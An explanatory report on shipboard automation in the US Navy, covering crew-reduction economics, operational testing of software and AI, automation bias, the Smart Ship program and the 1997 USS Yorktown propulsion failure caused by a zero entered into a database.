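# Automation failures on warships and how fast navies field untested AI

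## What is automated on a warship, and when does it count as verified?

Shipboard automation means computers doing work that sailors once did by hand, such as running the engines, steering, following aircraft on radar or aiming weapons. Navies have automated more of this work since the 1980s, partly to react faster and partly to reduce crews. Warships still carry many people. An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, the US Navy's most common surface warship, has 61 posts for sailors on duty at sea (watchstanders), and covering them in three shifts takes 163 people. These figures come from GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), a study of crew sizes by the audit office of the US Congress. About nine of the posts are for machinery and a dozen are for the bridge. Most of the other forty are for sensors, weapons and communications.

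### Engines, bridge and weapons

On older ships, watchstanders worked throughout the engineering plant, reading gauges and turning valves beside the machines. On a gas-turbine destroyer, a few people run nearly all of the plant from one room, the central control station. The U.S. Navy's *Machinery Control System for DDG-51 Class Ships*, a training manual for the Arleigh Burke class, describes four consoles there, each with its own computer: one for propulsion and auxiliary machinery, one for the electrical plant, one for damage control, and one where the engineering officer monitors the whole plant. More control units are in the two engine rooms. A sailor sets a speed, and the machinery control system adjusts the turbines, monitors temperatures and pressures, and raises an alarm when one goes outside its limits.

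When that system fails, the engines may stop, the power may go out, or the screens may show that the plant is healthy when it is not. The crew then has to go below and work the machinery from local controls, which is possible only if enough of them know how. The best-known case of such a failure is the cruiser USS Yorktown, which lost its engines in 1997. The software also keeps changing. *Evolution of the DDG 51 Machinery Control System* (Shah and Kade, 2011) traces how its connection to the ships' generators changed over nearly two decades and more than 60 destroyers. Navy engineers had closed their 1,000th report on the system by July 2015, according to *NAVSSES Reaches Milestone for DDG 51 Machinery Control System Process* (Battista, 2015). That count includes both faults and suggested improvements, so it is a better measure of how often the software changes than of how bad it is.

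Steering a ship the old way takes a helmsman, a sailor to pass engine orders, a quartermaster plotting the position on a paper chart, lookouts on both sides and aft, and an officer who combines the information. An integrated bridge system does much of this on a few screens. It takes the ship's position from GPS and its heading from a gyrocompass, draws both on an electronic chart, plots radar contacts, warns of collisions and can hold a course by autopilot. The slides of the Naval Postgraduate School's *Automation for Reduced Manning* set a target of two watchstanders on the bridge and one in engineering, with nobody on watch for damage control. A failure on the bridge can be harder to notice than a dead engine, because the chart may show the wrong position or the rudder may respond to a different console from the one the helmsman is using.

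Sailors in the combat information center, the room from which a crew follows contacts and directs the fighting, used to read ranges and bearings off radar screens, call them out and mark them by hand on plotting boards. The combat system now does this automatically. Aegis, the US Navy's main combat system, connects radar, displays and weapons, and keeps a running record of each detected object (a track) with a number, position, course and identity. On the newest destroyers it is used for air and missile defence, for fighting surface ships and submarines, and for strike missions, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Some modes let it fire without a further human order. If the system fails, the crew may not see an incoming missile, or a friendly jet may be labelled hostile. A hurried operator can also misread the display when all the data in the system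 is correct.

Automation comes in degrees in all these places. The Naval Research Advisory Committee's *Optimized Surface Ship Manning* (2000), the work of a panel of academics, industry people and retired officers, lists five:

1. A person acts without automation.
2. A person acts with advice from a computer.
3. A person acts and the machine serves as back-up.
4. The machine acts while a person supervises, looks for failures and takes over if necessary.
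5. The machine acts independently.

In most cases, the panel would leave ambiguous decisions to fire to a human, but it would consider full automation when time is exceptionally short.

### Why navies want fewer sailors, and why warships carry so many

Pay is the largest reason for cutting crews. The Naval Research Advisory Committee attributed 70 per cent of the cost of owning a ship to operating and supporting it, and 51 per cent of that to personnel, or about 36 per cent of the total. GAO's slightly lower shares in 2003 imply about a third. GAO's *Right Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) still put operating and support at about 70 per cent.

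GAO estimated that the DD(X), a destroyer still being designed, would save about $600 million per ship over 35 years with a crew of 150, compared with the 365 sailors on an Arleigh Burke destroyer. That is roughly $80,000 a year for each sailor cut. The estimate was illustrative and covered only personnel-related costs.

Recruiting is another reason for smaller crews. The advisory panel described young Americans who think of home as ashore, often have families, and can take their technical skills to industry. It also listed concern about casualties. A crew of 100 exposes fewer people than a crew of 300, but each of the 100 may be in more danger if too few are left to put out a fire. Nextgov's *Too clever by half*, an opinion piece from March 2000, raised this objection to a plan for a destroyer with 95 sailors, saying that Navy regulars would rather rely on shipmates than on software to direct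 damage control in a fight.

A warship carries more people than an ordinary day requires. After a hit, the crew has to fight fires, stop flooding, restore power and treat the wounded while other sailors keep the weapons working, and some of the people assigned to those jobs may be dead. Some peacetime tasks also need many people. In the 2003 figures, refuelling at sea takes 57 people on an Arleigh Burke, and flight operations take 41. Some repairs also cannot wait for port. In a survey that GAO published in 2024, 63 per cent of the executive officers (seconds in command) who responded said it was moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs under way with the sailors they had.

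Navy crews are large partly because of custom. When the US Navy ran certain ammunition and stores ships with its own sailors, they had crews of 435 and 508. The same kinds of ship sailed with 182 to 215 under the Military Sealift Command, which employs civilian mariners. The command puts 9 people at each station for passing cargo between ships, while the Navy puts 20. The comparison is not quite fair, since the civilian-run ships carry no weapons and their mariners are more experienced. But according to GAO, designers of British and Dutch frigates, which are warships, also cut crews by 30 to 40 per cent from the previous generation. They did so by deciding whether a person, software or hardware should do each task.

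The Naval Research Advisory Committee drew a curve of a ship's cost against its crew size. A ship with a very small crew is expensive because it relies on machines that cost more than the sailors they replace. As sailors are added, the cost falls to a minimum and then rises. That minimum is at a different crew size for peacetime patrols than for war, and designers have to pick one. The committee also noted that combat systems and operations account for about 60 per cent of the crew on American cruisers and destroyers, which limits the savings from automating the engine room and bridge.

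### What "verified" means

All of these savings depend on computers doing the absent sailors' work. A system is verified when evidence shows that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. An unverified system is one that a navy has fielded before such evidence exists, though it may still work well. Engineers often use "verification" more narrowly, to mean checking that a product matches its specification, but a product can match its specification and still be of little use to a crew.

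The main source of such evidence is the operational test, in which ordinary crews use a system in realistic conditions and testers independent of its builders judge the result. A missile that hits its target after the manufacturer's engineers have spent a week preparing it has not passed an operational test. US law (published on GovInfo) requires a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance* adds that the equipment should represent what the factory will produce, that the simulated threat should be adequate, and that trials should run from end to end where appropriate.

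Certification is an authority's formal statement that something meets a set of criteria, and it is only as reliable as the criteria and the evidence behind it. In 2003, GAO found that a new Navy directorate responsible for certifying that ships had the right crew size did not yet have a process or criteria for doing so.

Any system in service has one of four test histories. The current version may have passed a test in the conditions its crew will face. Testers may have tried it only in other conditions, or tried only an older version. Or they may never have run an operational test.

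One piece of equipment can go through several of these. The AN/SQQ-89A(V)15 is the anti-submarine combat system on American cruisers and destroyers. Ships deployed with a version called ACB-11 before its initial operational test, so DOT&E submitted a classified early report in December 2014. In March 2016, the Navy's testers completed everything except a cybersecurity trial. In 2020, DOT&E still listed ACB-11 as untested against midget submarines and coastal diesel submarines.

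Meanwhile, the software kept changing, with upgrades every two years according to DOT&E. The Navy deferred the ACB-11 cybersecurity trial three times in fiscal 2017 because the test ships were deployed or under repair. By that December, the test plan for a later version, ACB-13, already had approval. A crew using ACB-13 with only ACB-11 results would be relying on a test of an older version.

How far old test results carry over depends on what changed. A corrected label on a screen probably matters little. Aegis Baseline 10 is a bigger change, with a system design that DOT&E describes as updated from the Baseline 9 series. The Navy took delivery of the first destroyer with Baseline 10 in June 2023, began operational testing in fiscal 2024 and expects to finish the initial round in fiscal 2028. DOT&E also reports that the destroyer USS Michael Monsoor deployed partway through its initial operational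 test. Because many of the results are classified, an outsider can often learn whether a test took place but not how the system performed.

### Written rules and trained software

Most software on warships today follows rules that programmers wrote. For example, the combat system might mark an aircraft as unknown if it doesn't answer IFF, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. A reviewer can read that rule, trace what happens when the answer arrives late or garbled, and find the faulty line. Large programs still interact in ways that no reviewer foresees, and a rule without errors can still be a bad rule for a crowded strait, but reviewers can at least read the rule and debate what it does.

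To build software that learns from data, developers collect examples, such as thousands of pictures of ships labelled by type, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. The finished product consists of those numbers and ordinary code for multiplying and adding. Reviewers can find bugs in the code, but they can't tell from reading it how the system will classify a fishing boat in fog. The Department of Defense's manual for testers, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), warns that such models often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate, and that training twice on the same data can produce two different models.

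The evidence has to come mostly from trials, so the choice of trial data matters a great deal. The Department of Defense requires an independent test set that the developers never see. It must share no examples with the training data and must include some unlike anything in it. A system can also score high on accuracy and still miss many warships. Suppose a camera system looks at 1,000 vessels, of which 100 are warships, and labels 90 as warships, 80 of them correctly. Its accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 97 per cent. Its precision, the share of its warship labels that are right, is 89 per cent. Its recall, the share of real warships it found, is only 80 per cent, so it missed one in five. All three figures hold only for vessels and weather like those in the test.

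This makes the four possibilities harder to tell apart. New training data produces a new version even if the code is unchanged, and a move to different waters can mean that a good test no longer matches the conditions of use. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. The number of trials needed can partly be calculated. The 2024 manual did not cover generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Pentagon intended to add them once test procedures had matured.

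### Automation bias

People are part of any of these systems and can fail along with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. An officer shows this bias by believing a wrong electronic chart while a lookout reports rocks ahead. If it were too dark for anyone to see the rocks, believing the chart would just be bad luck, because the officer would have no evidence against it.

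The Naval Research Advisory Committee listed too much trust in automation among the causes of fatal air crashes, along with confusing symbols and crews who forgot which mode they had set. It also warned that too little trust leads people to ignore a machine when it is right. Smaller crews make it harder to judge when to trust the automation, because lookouts are a source of evidence. Under the DD(X) plans, cameras would help reduce eight posts around the officer of the deck, three of them lookouts, to one. If those cameras feed the same displays as everything else, the officer has fewer independent ways to discover that the displays are wrong. The Department of Defense tells its testers to examine the users as well as the machine, including whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react before it does harm.

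## What was the Smart Ship program, and what became of it?

In the mid-1990s, the US Navy's Smart Ship program used a working cruiser to find out how many sailors could be replaced with computers and better working rules. A panel of the Naval Research Advisory Committee had concluded that culture and tradition, more than any lack of technology, kept crews large. According to CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, the program was a response to that conclusion. Route Fifty's news story *Navy* credits the idea to Admiral Jeremy Boorda, the Chief of Naval Operations, who wanted to save money without making ships less safe. In October 1995 he ordered a search for ways to save manpower. Smart Ship grew out of that order, according to the Navy's *Smart Ship Impact on LPD 17 Design* (1997), a study of what the program meant for a new class of amphibious ships.

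The Navy chose USS Yorktown, a Ticonderoga-class cruiser with the Aegis combat system, for the Smart Ship program. It also assigned the Pacific Fleet destroyer USS Harry W. Hill to the program, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tomorrow's Fleet Part II*, and ran a parallel trial on the amphibious ship USS Rushmore. Smart Ship had no budget line of its own, so various Navy offices contributed the money, Dizard (1997) reported in *COTS guides design of USS Yorktown Smart Ship damage-control system*. The Navy asked industry for proposals and received more than 600.

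### What went aboard Yorktown

Most of the equipment was commercial off-the-shelf, meaning that the Navy bought it ready-made from the civilian market:

- **Machinery:** The Canadian company CAE supplied the machinery control system, called the Standard Monitoring Control System.
- **Damage control:** Another CAE system showed fires, flooding and the crew's response on one shared plan of the ship. Sailors could run fire pumps and shut some valves from its consoles.
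- **Bridge:** Sperry Marine supplied an integrated bridge system that updated its chart every 15 seconds and could steer a whole planned route by itself.
- **Condition monitoring:** Sensors logged the state of the machinery automatically, in place of sailors writing down readings.
- **Communications:** A wireless system called Hydra replaced some of the "phone talkers", sailors who stand by a telephone and relay messages.
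- **Network:** Fibre-optic cable connected all the computers, so that a sailor could open the same program in several parts of the ship.

The computers were toughened office PCs running Windows NT 4.0. The ship had 30 of them, each with 256 megabytes of memory, according to Route Fifty's *PCs let crew of USS Yorktown run a tight ship* (1997). The ship's electronics officer said that the Navy had picked Windows for its reliability, low cost and ease of integration. Young sailors also already knew Windows and needed no retraining, according to Rhea's *Smart ship* (1998). But Ron Redman, an Aegis program official, said in Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* that Unix, an older operating system, was better for controlling machinery, and that political pressure had forced Windows on the project.

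Installing the main systems on Yorktown took about 20 days in 1996. "We had to put them in the ship to find the problems," Commander Richard Rushton, then its captain, said in *The New Navy Smarter Ships, Smaller Crews* (Eisman, 1997). Yorktown then spent five months on counter-drug patrol in the Caribbean with a reduced crew.

### Equipment or working rules?

The crew changed its working rules at the same time, in ways that didn't require new computers, so it is hard to tell which savings came from the computers. Under a scheme called core/flex, a small core watch stayed on duty round the clock, "flex" teams came when called, and day workers did the routine maintenance. On the bridge, the helmsman took over the engine orders, the signalman doubled as forward lookout, and the watch no longer included a junior officer or a messenger.

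The U.S. Navy's 1997 study divides the watch posts that Yorktown eliminated as follows:

| Area | Posts cut by changed rules | Posts cut by equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 5 | 2 |
| Combat information center | 8 | 1 |
| Engineering | 3 | 4 |
| Damage control | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 16 | 20 |

Outside damage control, then, changed rules account for 16 of the 23 posts. The damage-control figure is the most debatable. Yorktown cut the sailors assigned to that work from 124 to 64, and its two captains explained the cut differently. Rushton said the ship had done it just by reorganising, with no fewer firefighters. His successor, Commander Eric Sweigard, credited technology. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Fewer Sailors, More Sensors For Navy Ships*) that most of the 124 had been messengers sent to look for damage, and that sensors and radios would now do that job. Both captains could be partly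 right, since a ship can only stop sending messengers if reports arrive some other way.

Sailors who stood watch also had other work, including maintenance and duties in battle, so when the Navy eliminated a watch post, it had to deal with that work before it could cut the sailor's job. It also added five positions for a new training department, because the remaining sailors had to know more. After these changes, it could do without 4 officers and 44 enlisted sailors.

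According to the Navy, total work on board fell by 9,000 hours a week, or 30 per cent. Divided by the crew size before and after, that implies each sailor's average week fell from about 80 hours to 64. But George Hegamin, a boatswain's mate, told Eisman that he and others in the deck force had more scrubbing and painting than ever. He also expected the officers to bring back the old watches if Yorktown ever sailed into danger, because they wouldn't trust the machines with lives at stake.

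### How many sailors, and how much money?

Published figures for the crew cut range from about 10 to 18 per cent. The Navy's own figures are the most specific. Nextgov's *Navy's 'Smart Ship' passes tests* (1997) reported them as a cut from 350 enlisted sailors and 26 officers to 306 and 22. The table compares the published figures, with percentages calculated from each account's numbers.

| Account | Crew before | Reduction | Share |
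|---|---|---|---|
| Nextgov | 376 | 48 | 13% |
| Eisman | 380 | 48 | 13% |
| Route Fifty | about 350 | 43 | 12% |
| Los Angeles Times | 350 | 52 | 15% |
| Rhea | 380 | 41 | 11% |
| Dizard | nearly 400 | about 70 | 18% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who is counted. The "before" figure of 350 covers only the enlisted crew, 376 includes the officers, and 380 is the usual complement for this class. The fall from about 350 to 307 is therefore almost the same as Nextgov's fall in enlisted sailors, and the "10 per cent" in some stories looks like the same cut rounded down.

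The figures also depend on the date. Rushton first removed 60 people, and the Navy restored 12 enlisted jobs before its operational testers cleared the ship, which left a reduction of 48. The figure of 52 jobs is harder to match to a date, though it is close to the 54 people Yorktown left ashore when it deployed. The Los Angeles Times credited all 52 to improved computers, but the Navy's own breakdown contradicts this. No later account supports Dizard's figure of 70, which dates from July 1997.

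The Navy's assessment gives a saving of $2.8 million a year in operating costs. At the Navy's average costs of $75,726 for an officer and $33,623 for an enlisted sailor, cutting 48 people accounts for about $1.8 million of that. The other million presumably came from things like maintenance, where Rushton reported a 46 per cent drop in routine work. Nextgov's figure of $25 million a year can't be right for a single ship, because saving that much through crew cuts would have meant removing about 740 enlisted sailors, roughly twice Yorktown's entire crew.

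Savings of $2.8 million a year would repay the equipment's cost of about $8 million in three years, but the Navy expected the technology to take 17 years to pay for itself. If both figures use the same cost, the equipment saved less than half a million dollars a year, about a sixth of the total, and most of the savings came from the changed rules. This is a rough inference, because the Navy may have used a higher cost to calculate the payback, but it is consistent with the count of watch posts.

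### The attempt to copy it on 27 cruisers

The admiral in charge of the Atlantic surface fleet called Smart Ship a clear success, and the Navy decided to put similar controls on the rest of the class. In December 1997, only three months after Yorktown's engine failure, it invited fixed-price bids for the controls on 26 ships. Four companies bid, but all of their first proposals had too many deficiencies for the Navy's evaluators to score, according to GAO's *Electronic Design, Inc* (1998), a ruling on a losing bidder's complaint.

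After further talks, the Navy chose Litton, the company that had built the cruisers' original controls, for $138,624,300 in May 1998. GAO upheld the complaint that August because the Navy had not properly weighed price and had considered about 1,700 pages from Litton beyond a 150-page limit without offering the other bidders the same chance. The Navy ran the competition again, this time for 27 ships. GAO's *Electronic Design, Inc* (1999), which rejected a second complaint, records that Litton won with a lower price of $129,875,000 and that work resumed on 4 February 1999. Stories from 1998 therefore give the contract's value as $138 million, while later ones give less. The Navy had planned the first installation for July 1998, so by then the program was at least seven months late.

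The new price was about $4.8 million per ship, well below the cost of Yorktown's equipment. Litton's marine division had supplied Yorktown's bridge system, but Litton's machinery controls were a new design, with the company's own consoles and units for collecting sensor data. A Litton manager called it "a quantum leap into COTS" (commercial off-the-shelf). Yorktown's months at sea had tested CAE's machinery software, so they were weak evidence about Litton's.

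USS Ticonderoga was the first ship to get the new system. The installation was supposed to take nine weeks but took 70, according to Walsh's *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'*. The captain's reports repeatedly described basic problems in the software design, slow corrections, hardware failures and late training manuals. Ticonderoga completed its sea trials in June 2000, 18 months behind schedule according to StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2000), and the Navy accepted the ship with some deficiencies unresolved. The second ship, USS Monterey, took 20 weeks, still more than double the original plan for Ticonderoga.

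Navy officials told Walsh that a single installation may have cost Litton more than $30 million, nearly a quarter of the fixed price it was to receive for all 27 ships. Litton asked to change the terms, and in early January 2001 the two sides agreed to end its role after four ships, with options for four more. Walsh's account gives the month but not the year. The year must be 2001 because the agreement followed Ticonderoga's trials in the summer of 2000, and *Navy pushing bridge-combat systems integration for new surface warships*, also by Walsh, describes the same January decision, refers to 2000 as past and reports that Northrop Grumman was buying Litton.

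The Navy gave the remaining work to its own ship-systems engineers in Philadelphia, who planned a simpler version. Litton had intended to fit 34 consoles, each able to monitor and control the machinery, but Navy officials now said the cruisers did not need that much. They also dropped at least one new fibre-optic network and kept the old copper cable, because the ship's systems did not send enough data to justify replacing it.

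Walsh links this retreat to Yorktown's 1997 failure, which made senior officers wary of commercial equipment. The dates suggest that cost and delay mattered more. The Navy sought bids three months after the failure and changed its plans only after Ticonderoga's 70 weeks. Engineers on the program blamed the hurried attempt to impose a complete set of commercial controls on old machinery.

Other ships had similar trouble. In 1998 the Navy stopped work on Rushmore for a few weeks when costs went many millions of dollars over budget, according to Route Fifty's *Cost overruns suspend Smart Ship installation* (1998). In spring 2000 the Navy cancelled a planned competition to equip Rushmore's sister ships, citing a lack of funds. It also dropped a proposal for a similar program on the Arleigh Burke destroyers, whose controls Lockheed Martin kept updating in small steps.

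### What cruisers received afterwards

The Smart Ship name remained in use after the Litton contract ended. In 2001 USS Mobile Bay received Smart Ship equipment during eight months in dry dock, according to Maritime Reporter's *USS Mobile Bay Gets "Smart" at NASSCO* (2001). A Northrop Grumman team installed it under the direction of the Philadelphia engineers and gave the crew 12 days of intensive training. The ship's new crew size was to be based on data from the work. This was more cautious than the approach on Yorktown, where 60 people were removed first and some were later brought back.

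By 2004 the Navy planned to modernise 22 of the 27 cruisers, starting in fiscal 2006. In *USN AEGIS Cruiser Modernization Program*, Lundquist (2004) lists nearly everything from the original experiment among the planned upgrades: wireless communications, an integrated bridge, condition monitoring, and automated control of machinery, fuel and damage control. The plan also brought back the fibre-optic network. It left out the five oldest ships, including Yorktown and Ticonderoga, on which the Navy had learned most of its lessons.

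In 2006, ten years after Yorktown's conversion, a related program called Integrated Ship Controls was still buying parts to replace analogue consoles on cruisers with digital workstations, according to Marine Link's *L-3 Henschel Awarded Contract* (2006). The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the company behind the bridge equipment has delivered more than 200 integrated bridge systems since the mid-1990s, some to foreign navies.

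The new working rules cost far less than the equipment but also spread slowly. In April 2000 the Naval Research Advisory Committee complained that core/flex was still not standard practice, although a squadron of destroyers had tried it too. Planners of new ships told the panel they weren't using it because it was "not policy" or because nobody had proven the savings. Yorktown had permission to keep paperless maintenance logs but had to produce paper ones whenever inspectors came aboard.

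## Why did USS Yorktown lose its engines in 1997?

USS Yorktown lost its engines because a sailor typed a zero into a database and the machinery control software had no check to reject it. When the software tried to divide by the zero, the computers that controlled the engines crashed. Yorktown's first Smart Ship captain later said the project had left such checks out on purpose. The software was a prototype that its builder had installed in a hurry.

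Most of the public evidence comes from 1998 news stories in Government Computer News (GCN), a trade paper whose archive is now on Route Fifty's site. The stories quote both of Yorktown's captains, the builder and the Navy's critics, who contradict one another on several points. The Navy does not appear to have published the software or the ship's logs.

### What happened on 21 September

Yorktown was on manoeuvres off Cape Charles, Virginia, that Sunday. The machinery control system, CAE's Standard Monitoring Control System (SMCS), did not show that a fuel valve was closed. SMCS normally reported a valve's position without calibration. "So this petty officer started playing with the data," the captain, Commander Eric Sweigard, told Route Fifty. The petty officer opened the Remote Data Base Manager program and entered a zero.

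Vice Admiral Henry Giffin, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's surface ships, described what happened next in a memo he wrote on 24 October 1997 to end rumours. According to Route Fifty's account of the memo, the computers could not divide by zero, the database overflowed, and all the consoles on the network crashed, along with the 27 "miniature remote terminal units", each a PC with two processors. The ship lost control of its propulsion and, according to fleet officials, lay dead in the water for about 2 hours and 45 minutes.

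The crew asked CAE for help. The company responded within two hours with a workaround that let the ship reboot its entire control system, according to its marketing manager, Roger Baker, in GCN's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998; a LAN is a local area network). Petty Officer Phillip Cramer said that the crew only had to change the zero to any other number and everything came back. The crew therefore probably spent most of the time without engines working out what was wrong.

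Other accounts differ in the details. Stutz (1998), in *Sunk by Windows NT*, reported that the network had 16 computers and quoted a fleet spokesman who said the stoppage lasted about two and a half hours. Sweigard said the crew restored the network in about two hours. These times may measure different things, since the crew had to restart the network before using it to run the engines.

### How one zero could stop 27 computers

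Without the code, the mechanism is partly guesswork. Suppose that the software works out a valve's position by dividing a sensor reading by a calibration number, which a sailor can edit:

```
factor   = database.read("fuel valve calibration")
position = sensor_reading / factor
show(position)
```

A reading of 40 and a calibration number of 50 give 0.8, so the screen shows the valve as 80 per cent open. If the calibration number is zero, the division has no answer. The processor signals an error, and the operating system stops the program unless the programmer has written instructions for that case. A check at the moment of entry prevents the problem:

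```
if new_factor == 0:
    refuse the entry and keep the old factor
```

Without the check, the zero might still stop only one program on one computer. It does far more damage if every terminal runs the same program and reads the same database:

```
on every terminal, many times a minute:
    factor   = shared_database.read("fuel valve calibration")
    position = sensor_reading / factor    # stops here if factor is 0
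    control_engines(position)             # never runs
```

Every terminal reads the same zero and stops at the same line. A spare terminal would fail too because it reads the same database, and restarting doesn't help while the zero is still there. This would explain why Cramer could restore everything by changing one number. It also agrees with the account of Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer at the Atlantic Fleet Technical Support Center in Norfolk, who said the computers failed "one after the other" because the software shared bad data.

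The sketch does not explain the overflow in Giffin's memo. The news stories call it a database overload, a database overflow or a buffer overflow, but these are not the same. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than its reserved space can hold and may damage whatever is stored next to it. A full database may simply refuse new entries. In *USS Yorktown*, a student paper from the University of Koblenz-Landau, Lotz (2003) suggests that repeated division errors filled the system's temporary memory and then overwrote the memory of the propulsion system. That could stop one computer, but each of the 27 terminals had its own memory, so something must still have carried the fault across the network.

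Ben Tipps, a manager at Litton, told Rhea that the ship's motor controls used to take their instructions from the engine room but now took them from the automated system over the fibre-optic network. His description explains how losing the network could stop the engines. Tipps thought the main problem was that the Navy had laid digital procedures over old analogue data networks, but he had a reason to blame those networks because Litton was about to sell the Navy a replacement. Ron Redman, the Aegis program official who had criticised the choice of Windows, added that Yorktown had no backup systems.

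None of these accounts explains why the crew didn't run the engines by hand from local controls. Crews on similar ships had done this sort of thing before. Commander Craig Madsen was in charge of main propulsion on the destroyer USS Paul F. Foster when its engineering controls failed in the late 1970s. In Proceedings' *Comment and Discussion*, he wrote that repeated drills had taught him to restore the ship's systems and his team to back them up manually. Yorktown had cut seven engineering watch posts, which may have made manual recovery harder, but no one involved is on record as saying so.

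### Was the ship towed, and had it failed before?

The first news story about the failure, in July 1998, cited DiGiorgio as saying that Yorktown had been towed into Norfolk. Fleet officials and Sweigard denied it, as did DiGiorgio, who wrote in GCN's *Letters to the Editor* (1998) that he had never said so. The paper stood by its story.

DiGiorgio's own article, *The Smart Ship Is Not the Answer* (U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings, June 1998), probably explains the confusion. According to GCN's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998), DiGiorgio noted that the September problem took two days of maintenance at the pier, and that the ship had needed a tow after similar earlier failures. A reporter could easily have merged the two statements. The two days of maintenance are also compatible with the Navy's 2 hours and 45 minutes, because the crew could have got the ship moving at sea and left the full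 repair for port.

Yorktown very probably reached Norfolk without a tow on 21 September. Captain Richard Rushton, Sweigard's predecessor, said it returned on emergency power. Sweigard said that the crew restored the network on the way in and that the ship used its own power. Both accounts can be right if Yorktown set off on its two emergency units before the main engines were back, but then it was not motionless for the whole 2 hours and 45 minutes. Sweigard is the better witness because Rushton had left command in June.

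It is harder to settle whether Yorktown needed a tow on other occasions. Redman said system failures had made a tow necessary several times, but Rushton said the ship had never needed one. Redman worked for the Aegis program, so he had little to gain from inventing tows, but Rushton had commanded the ship for most of the period in question. Neither man gave dates in the news stories.

There is better evidence that the engines had failed before. Giffin called the September failure the only propulsion casualty involving the control system since 2 May 1997, when the Navy froze the software, but his statement covers less than six months. Rushton told GCN that Yorktown had lost propulsion twice before to buffer overflows while using the Smart Ship equipment, and that each time the crew had known the cause and recovered quickly. Rhea, summarising Rushton's reply to DiGiorgio in Proceedings, reported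 two power losses of about 30 minutes each and attributed them to the way crewmen interpreted the data. Rhea dated them to September 1997, but no other account of the September failure includes two half-hour losses, so they are more likely the two earlier failures Rushton described to GCN.

CAE installed SMCS in October 1996. If both Giffin and Rushton were right, the two earlier failures happened between then and May 1997, and Yorktown lost propulsion at least three times in its first year with the system. Redman's total would be higher, since he spoke of numerous software failures, including shutdowns caused by Windows NT, but he did not say how many stopped the engines.

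### The sailor, the application or Windows?

By November 1998, Navy officials were blaming human error. The petty officer was wrong to use trial and error on the ship's machinery data, but SMCS had already shown the valve's status incorrectly. CAE had also given the crew a maintenance terminal for making adjustments, which Baker said it would not normally have provided. The network engineer Gil Young pointed out in GCN's *Letters to the Editor* (1999) that zero is a natural entry for a closed valve, and Lotz argues that the sailor could not have known how the software would use the number. Because one plausible entry could stop the ship, more careful data entry would not be much of a remedy.

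DiGiorgio, who had serviced automated controls on Navy ships for 26 years, blamed Windows NT and compared running a warship on it to "hoping that luck will be in our favor". One of his arguments relied on the mistaken claim that a $2.95 calculator gives zero when dividing by zero and then carries on. Brian Markey, the head of a software company, reported in another of GCN's *Letters to the Editor* (1998) that he had tried this on three calculators and got error messages from all of them. Markey added that NT handles the error almost exactly as Unix does, by notifying the program and shutting it down if it doesn't handle the error itself.

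An Air Force employee wrote to GCN with a reasonable objection: operating systems had protected other users from one faulty program since the early 1970s, so NT should have contained the error. That would be right if Windows crashed on the 27 terminals. But if each terminal was running its own copy of the faulty program and reading the same zero, Windows could have worked correctly on all of them and the ship would still have stopped, as it would have with Unix. According to Giffin's memo, the terminals crashed, but it is unclear from the published extracts whether Windows crashed or only SMCS did.

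The evidence against the application is stronger. CAE, which had an interest in the matter because it had built SMCS, insisted that NT played no role. But CAE officials also said that newer versions of SMCS would have prevented the overload after a zero, in effect admitting that Yorktown's version lacked that protection. Baker said that NT ran only the user interface, and that the underlying control code, written in the programming language Ada, was basically the same as in 1993. Rushton, who defended the project against DiGiorgio, also attributed its problems to "programs, database and code". DiGiorgio criticized the same design when he complained that the system did little to isolate errors, and his criticism holds whichever operating system the ship used.

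Redman may still have been right that NT caused other shutdowns on Yorktown, though he thought it might become more reliable with time. An anonymous engineer close to the project told Stutz that nobody had really evaluated either NT or Unix. But a poor choice of operating system would not by itself explain what happened on 21 September.

The Navy's chief information officer, Ann Miller, opened an inquiry in the summer of 1998 to decide between these explanations. Her deputy, Ron Turner, ran it and said early on that the cause looked like "a basic programming problem" and not NT. Miller had recently ordered that all new Navy applications run under NT, so a finding against NT would have called her policy into question.

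Navy officials expected the inquiry's report in November 1998, but the Navy does not appear to have published it. In August 2000, a Microsoft representative defended NT on the mailing list Politech (2000) by citing the news story in which Navy officials blamed human error. An official report clearing NT would have been a much better defence, so the representative's failure to cite one suggests that none was public. Turner's provisional view is still the closest thing to an official technical finding.

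### How did the ship pass?

David Schreder, a CAE engineer, said the company would usually have spent about three years on a project like this. It finished Yorktown's in eight months to meet the ship's deployment schedule. Baker said that Yorktown went to sea "without formal testing and software certification", which CAE's products normally go through. Rushton said that, until the wiring was complete, the project intentionally left out the safeguards on data fields that a production system would have.

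But the Navy's evaluators approved the ship, as this timeline, drawn mostly from GCN, shows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1996 | CAE installs SMCS on Yorktown |
| March 1997 | The Navy's operational testers find no major deficiencies and recommend the system for other ships |
| 2 May 1997 | The Navy freezes the software |
| June 1997 | The assessment period ends and Rushton's command with it |
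| 19 September 1997 | The Atlantic Fleet's surface force forwards a report that Yorktown met all mission requirements |
| 21 September 1997 | Yorktown loses its engines |
| 17 October 1997 | The Atlantic Fleet's commander in chief approves the final report, which does not mention the failure |
| 24 October 1997 | Giffin describes the failure in a memo |
| June 1998 | DiGiorgio's article appears |

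Two other Navy bodies, the Manpower Analysis Center and the Propulsion Examining Board, which inspects ships' engineering plants, also judged the systems ready for the fleet. These approvals are consistent with what Baker said, because he was talking about the tests and certification that software normally goes through before delivery, while the Navy's evaluators were judging a working ship. A crew can run a ship well for months without anyone entering a zero in the wrong field. The March assessment also came before the software freeze in May, so the version that failed in September may have differed slightly from the one tested.

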